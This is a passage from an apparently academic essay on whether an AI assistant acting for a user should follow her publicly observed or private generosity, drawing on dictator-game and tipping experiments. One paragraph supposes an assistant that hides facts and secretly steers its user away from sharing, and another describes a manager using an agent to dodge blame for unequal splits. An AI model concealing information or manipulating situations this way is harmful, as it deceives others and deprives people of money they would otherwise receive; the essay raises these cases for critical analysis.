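These remedies may be unnecessary if the setting stays the same. Someone who gives only because the recipient will know about it will keep giving as long as that remains true. An agent that assigns her a β of 0.6 is wrong about why she gives, but it will still predict her choices correctly. A simple model is also easier to estimate from a few choices, and its errors are easier to find. A scheduling assistant that only has to predict how two colleagues will divide shared tasks when each can see what the other does may never need to know why they divide them fairly.

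The evidence from stable settings partly supports this reply. Bruhin and colleagues' types predicted students' choices three months later under the same anonymous conditions, and using a single SVO for each merge noticeably improved predictions of drivers' behavior. But designers should be wary of the claim that the setting hasn't changed, because the agent may change it. Suppose that an agent learns how a manager splits bonuses while she announces them in person, and then starts proposing the splits itself. She can now approve an unequal split and let others blame the software, which she couldn't do when the agent was learning her habits.

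### Should an agent serve the watched choice or the unwatched one?

An agent that only predicts its partner's behavior can use a different estimate for each setting, but one that acts for her must sometimes choose which of her behaviors to follow. Suppose an assistant has seen its user tip 20 percent when the waiter is standing there and nothing when she pays through an app. The assistant now handles all her payments, and no waiter sees who decided on the tip. It has to decide whether to tip as she does in front of a waiter or as she does in the app.

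One view is that what the user chooses when no one is watching shows what she really wants. Dana and colleagues recall the story in Plato's *Republic* of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to murder the king. Plato's character Glaucon argues that a just person with such a ring would act the same as an unjust one. Some experiments give this view milder support. Some people gave up money to leave a dictator game in which they had planned to share, and DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that half of the people who donated at the door would rather have avoided the visit. On this view, an assistant that always tipped 20 percent would keep spending its user's money because of social pressure she no longer feels.

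But the user may regret the choice she makes when unwatched. Some people who chose to stay ignorant in Grossman and van der Weele's experiment said they wanted to avoid a bad conscience, which suggests that they accepted the standard they were avoiding. Some people also still give in private. Dictators in Dana and colleagues' private game planned to give $1.79 on average, compared with $2.67 in the standard game run alongside it, a difference that could be due to chance. If the user thinks that waiters deserve tips but forgets or finds excuses when she uses the app, an agent that copies her app payments would turn her occasional lapse into a regular practice.

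A third view is that her behavior reflects exactly what she wants, which is to be generous when people expect it and to keep her money otherwise. An assistant that acted on this view would do more than copy her. It would look for ways to avoid sharing without anyone knowing, steer her away from people who might ask for money, and hide facts that would make her feel obliged to share. This would give her more moral wiggle room at the expense of people who would otherwise have received money.

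Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no record of her tips can show which of these views is right. The assistant could ask her, but she might give the answer that makes her look good, because an assistant that asks is a kind of audience. Asking still has an advantage over guessing. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated less when they had to spell out what a machine should do than when they could set a vague goal, and people may also be less stingy when they have to spell it out. If the user has to write "never tip through the app", the decision is plainly hers, whereas an assistant that infers the same rule from her behavior lets her benefit from it without having chosen it.
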